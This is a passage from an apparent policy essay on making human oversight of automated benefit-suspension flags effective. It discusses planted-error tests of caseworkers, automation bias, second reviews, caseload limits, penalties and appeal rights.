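A regulator could prepare 200 files about invented claimants, each with a wrong flag, and add two a day to a caseworker's queue for 100 working days. Because the claimants are invented, no real family could lose money, which was the danger that led Spain's AESIA to confine such exercises to test environments. If 3 percent of the agency's ordinary flags are wrong, the extra files would raise the share of wrong flags in her queue only to about 3.6 percent. Keeping that share low matters because automation bias is especially likely when a system usually works, as Sterz and colleagues explain, so a test full of errors would keep her more alert than her real job does.

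She catches 80 of the 200, a detection rate of 40 percent. With *p* for the rate and *n* for the number of planted errors, the usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/200) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.07

Her true rate for errors of this kind therefore plausibly lies between about 33 and 47 percent. If the law required overseers to catch at least half, the regulator could conclude that she falls short, since even the upper end is below 50 percent. But it could not rank her office below another whose caseworker caught 90 errors, because chance alone could easily produce that gap.

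The regulator could also estimate the harm. With nine wrong flags a day, a caseworker who catches 40 percent lets through 5.4 wrongful suspensions a day, or about 1,190 in a year of 220 working days. The interval gives a range of roughly 1,050 to 1,320. These estimates assume that she finds real errors as readily as planted ones, and that somebody has measured the 3 percent.

The regulator could not conclude that the caseworker was careless without testing her again under different conditions. If she caught 150 of another 200 errors when she had ten minutes for each file, the main cause would be her workload, and the agency should be held accountable for it. If she still caught about 80, the regulator would next look at the screen, her training and the information in the file. Used this way, the test gives a forum some evidence for matching consequences to control, as premise 5 requires.

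The caseworker's average catch rate can also obscure which kinds of error she misses. Suppose a recent letter contradicts the payroll data in 100 of the planted files, and the agency has confused two people with similar names in the other 100. She might catch 70 of the first kind and only 10 of the second. Better training on letters would not help the people whose identities were confused. The regulator should also compare her results for different groups of claimants, and plant correct flags to see how many she wrongly reverses. If she reversed 10 of 200 correct flags, her rate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 percent.

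*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a similar test on doctors, a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked. Some physicians formed their own view before they saw the system's answer. This remedy had worked in earlier experiments but didn't help here, and in the final block these physicians did worse than the others, at 52 percent against 65. The study used one laboratory task, 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Even so, a legislature should hesitate to require every office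 to use this remedy without testing it there first.

### How an organisation could game the test

An agency that knew the test was coming could reduce the caseworker's workload or give the queue to its best employee. It could offer to write the planted files itself and make the errors obvious. If the invented claimants had odd reference numbers, staff would soon tell each other how to spot them. The agency could also tell staff to reverse anything doubtful, which would raise the detection rate but leave many more people with overpayments to repay.

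The regulator can prevent most of this by writing the files itself, choosing the dates and counting wrongful reversals. It could model the planted errors on suspensions that tribunals have overturned, so that they resemble real ones. A conscientious caseworker who telephones an invented claimant will still discover the test, although caseworkers with ninety seconds per file rarely telephone anyone. Planting files in the ordinary queue avoids much of the burden that Laux and Ruschemeier foresaw in re-enacting an office's working day, but the regulator would still have to write 200 convincing case histories.

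### Checks on ordinary work

A second review of real cases avoids the artificiality of planted errors. Another official reinvestigates a random sample of the caseworker's approvals without knowing what she decided. If the official examined 300 approved suspensions and found six that were wrong, the error rate would be 2 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4 percent. At 40 minutes a file, the review would take one person almost 27 working days. It measures the harm to real claimants, which planted errors do not, but it is less precise, and the reviewer may miss the same things the caseworker missed. A regulator would therefore want to use both methods.

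Caseload limits are much easier to enforce, but a legislature has to choose a number. The agency could find one by planting errors in files and measuring how many of them reviewers catch at two, five, ten and twenty minutes a file. The regulator would then set the limit near the point where more time no longer led reviewers to catch many more errors. Different kinds of decision would need different limits.

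An oversight mandate should protect overseers from retaliation for overriding decisions, as the EU's Platform Work Directive already does for platforms' staff. More time or training won't help an overseer who fears that overriding will harm her career. Retaliation is hard to prove when it takes the form of a missed promotion, but an inspector could compare the appraisals of caseworkers who override often with those of colleagues who seldom do, after allowing for how often each was right. A confidential line to the regulator would also help staff whose managers don't want to hear about a fault.

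Published override rates would let journalists and claimants' groups ask questions. An override rate is a poor measure of oversight on its own, but it is informative when compared with the error rate from a second review. Green proposes that agencies track overrides to find racial disparities, and Laux proposes that they publish overseers' test results. Sterz and colleagues write that people who feel accountable may be more attentive, but may also become stressed or avoid decisions they would have to defend, which is a reason to publish results by office rather than by name.

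### Whether heavier penalties would help

Organisations already face large fines and claims for compensation. Whether larger ones would make overseers more effective depends on what organisations have to do to avoid them.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model that Bauer published in September 2026, seems at first to address this. Bauer imagines a company that sells expert work produced with AI and claims to have capable people behind it. To make the claim credible, the company promises to pay the client *L* if the work fails. Let *v* be the value at stake and *θ* the chance that the client can prove the failure. The promise fully compensates the client on average only if *L* is at least *v*/*θ*. For a €100,000 job whose failure the client could prove half the time, the company must promise €200,000. It must also have that much money, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment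 larger than the loss. Bauer then argues that courts' willingness depends on whether they see such promises working in the market, so the law can settle on either a generous cap for these payments or compensation for the loss alone, and stay there.

Bauer has checked the core of the argument by computer, so those conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions are too weak to support a policy on fines. Bauer assumes that courts would protect a legitimate interest in keeping human experts able to step in, though he knows of no court that has recognised one. He also assumes that every contract sets the highest payment the law might allow. He calibrated the main quantities from legal sources and an earlier paper of his own rather than estimating them from data. Above all, the model covers only penalty clauses between companies and their clients, not regulators' fines or people such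 as benefits claimants, who have no contract to negotiate.

Two of Bauer's points do apply to human oversight. Penalties must be larger when failure is harder to prove, and failed oversight is very hard to prove. Regulators can observe that a company assigned and trained someone, but that is a poor measure of whether that person can catch errors.

In an example with invented figures, a private insurer with the benefits agency's workflow faces a €10 million fine if an inspector finds its oversight ineffective. Good paperwork costs €20,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a fine from 10 percent to 2 percent, which lowers the expected annual fine by €800,000. Six more reviewers would cost €300,000 a year. Because the inspector reads only the paperwork, hiring them would cut the chance only from 2 percent to 1 percent, which lowers the expected annual fine by €100,000. The insurer therefore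 buys the paperwork and hires nobody. Hiring the reviewers would save it money only if the fine exceeded €30 million.

Now suppose that the inspector plants errors to test the reviewers, and that their results cut the chance of a fine from 10 percent to 2 percent. Hiring them reduces the insurer's expected fines by €800,000, so the insurer hires them without any increase in the fine. A legislature that wants better oversight would therefore gain more from changing what inspectors measure than from raising the maximum fine. Heavy fines can also discourage organisations from testing their own reviewers, because testing creates evidence against them. A regulator could offset this by reducing the penalty for organisations that look for errors, report them and compensate the people affected.

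### Leaving a decision to the machine, with a strong appeal

Some decisions might be better without an overseer. Green's scheme allows an agency to rely mainly or wholly on an algorithm when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision follows fixed rules. In such cases, too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Laux gives an example from aviation, where some manufacturers build flight systems that can override the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot override the system.

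Full automation also makes it clear who decided. The benefits agency could not tell a claimant that a trained officer had reviewed her case, so its managers would have to defend the model. The caseworker could spend her time on people who had complained.

Appeals would have to be common to replace a caseworker's review. If she catches 40 percent of wrongful suspensions, appeals would correct as many only if 40 percent of the people wrongly suspended appealed and won. Cigna expected about 5 percent of patients to appeal a denial from its automated system. A family that has lost its income has more reason to appeal than a patient with a $350 bill, but people who are ill or cannot read the letter may not manage to appeal.

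A strong appeal right would therefore have to start before the harm. The agency could write to each flagged claimant, say which payroll record caused the flag, and keep paying for two weeks while waiting for a reply. If half of the nine sent proof in time, 4.5 would never lose a payment, and the caseworker would see evidence that had not been in the file. The agency would also pay two more weeks of benefits to everyone the model flagged correctly. Crick argues more generally that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same system as monitoring and technical intervention. In the EU, the agency would also need a statute authorising the automation.

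### Keeping the machine out

By contrast, Green argues that some decisions should not involve an algorithm at all. He would leave a decision to people when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, and ban a use altogether when it crosses a red line. He argues that better oversight can even do harm in such cases. If reviewers caught every false match in police facial recognition, critics would find it harder to argue that the police should not use it.

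Another argument is that the need for human judgement depends on the kind of decision. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq for the view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, and Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. On that reasoning, an official's judgement is needed to decide whether two people who share a flat and some of their bills are living as a couple, but not whether a claimant had a job in March, which is a matter of record.

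Removing the algorithm also has drawbacks. Officials vary in how they decide cases, and Green accepts that in some studies algorithms predicted outcomes more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants did. An agency without a model would need another way to find lapsed claims, and random checks would trouble many more people who were entitled to their money.

The benefits agency could use different arrangements for different claims. It could let software correct duplicate records, with notice and a right to object. It could have the model send claimants queries about payroll discrepancies before anyone considers a suspension. It could refer questions about couples to an official who hears both people and sees no score. The agency would still have to sort the claims, and if it used a model to do this, Green's demand for a public justification would apply to the sorting too.
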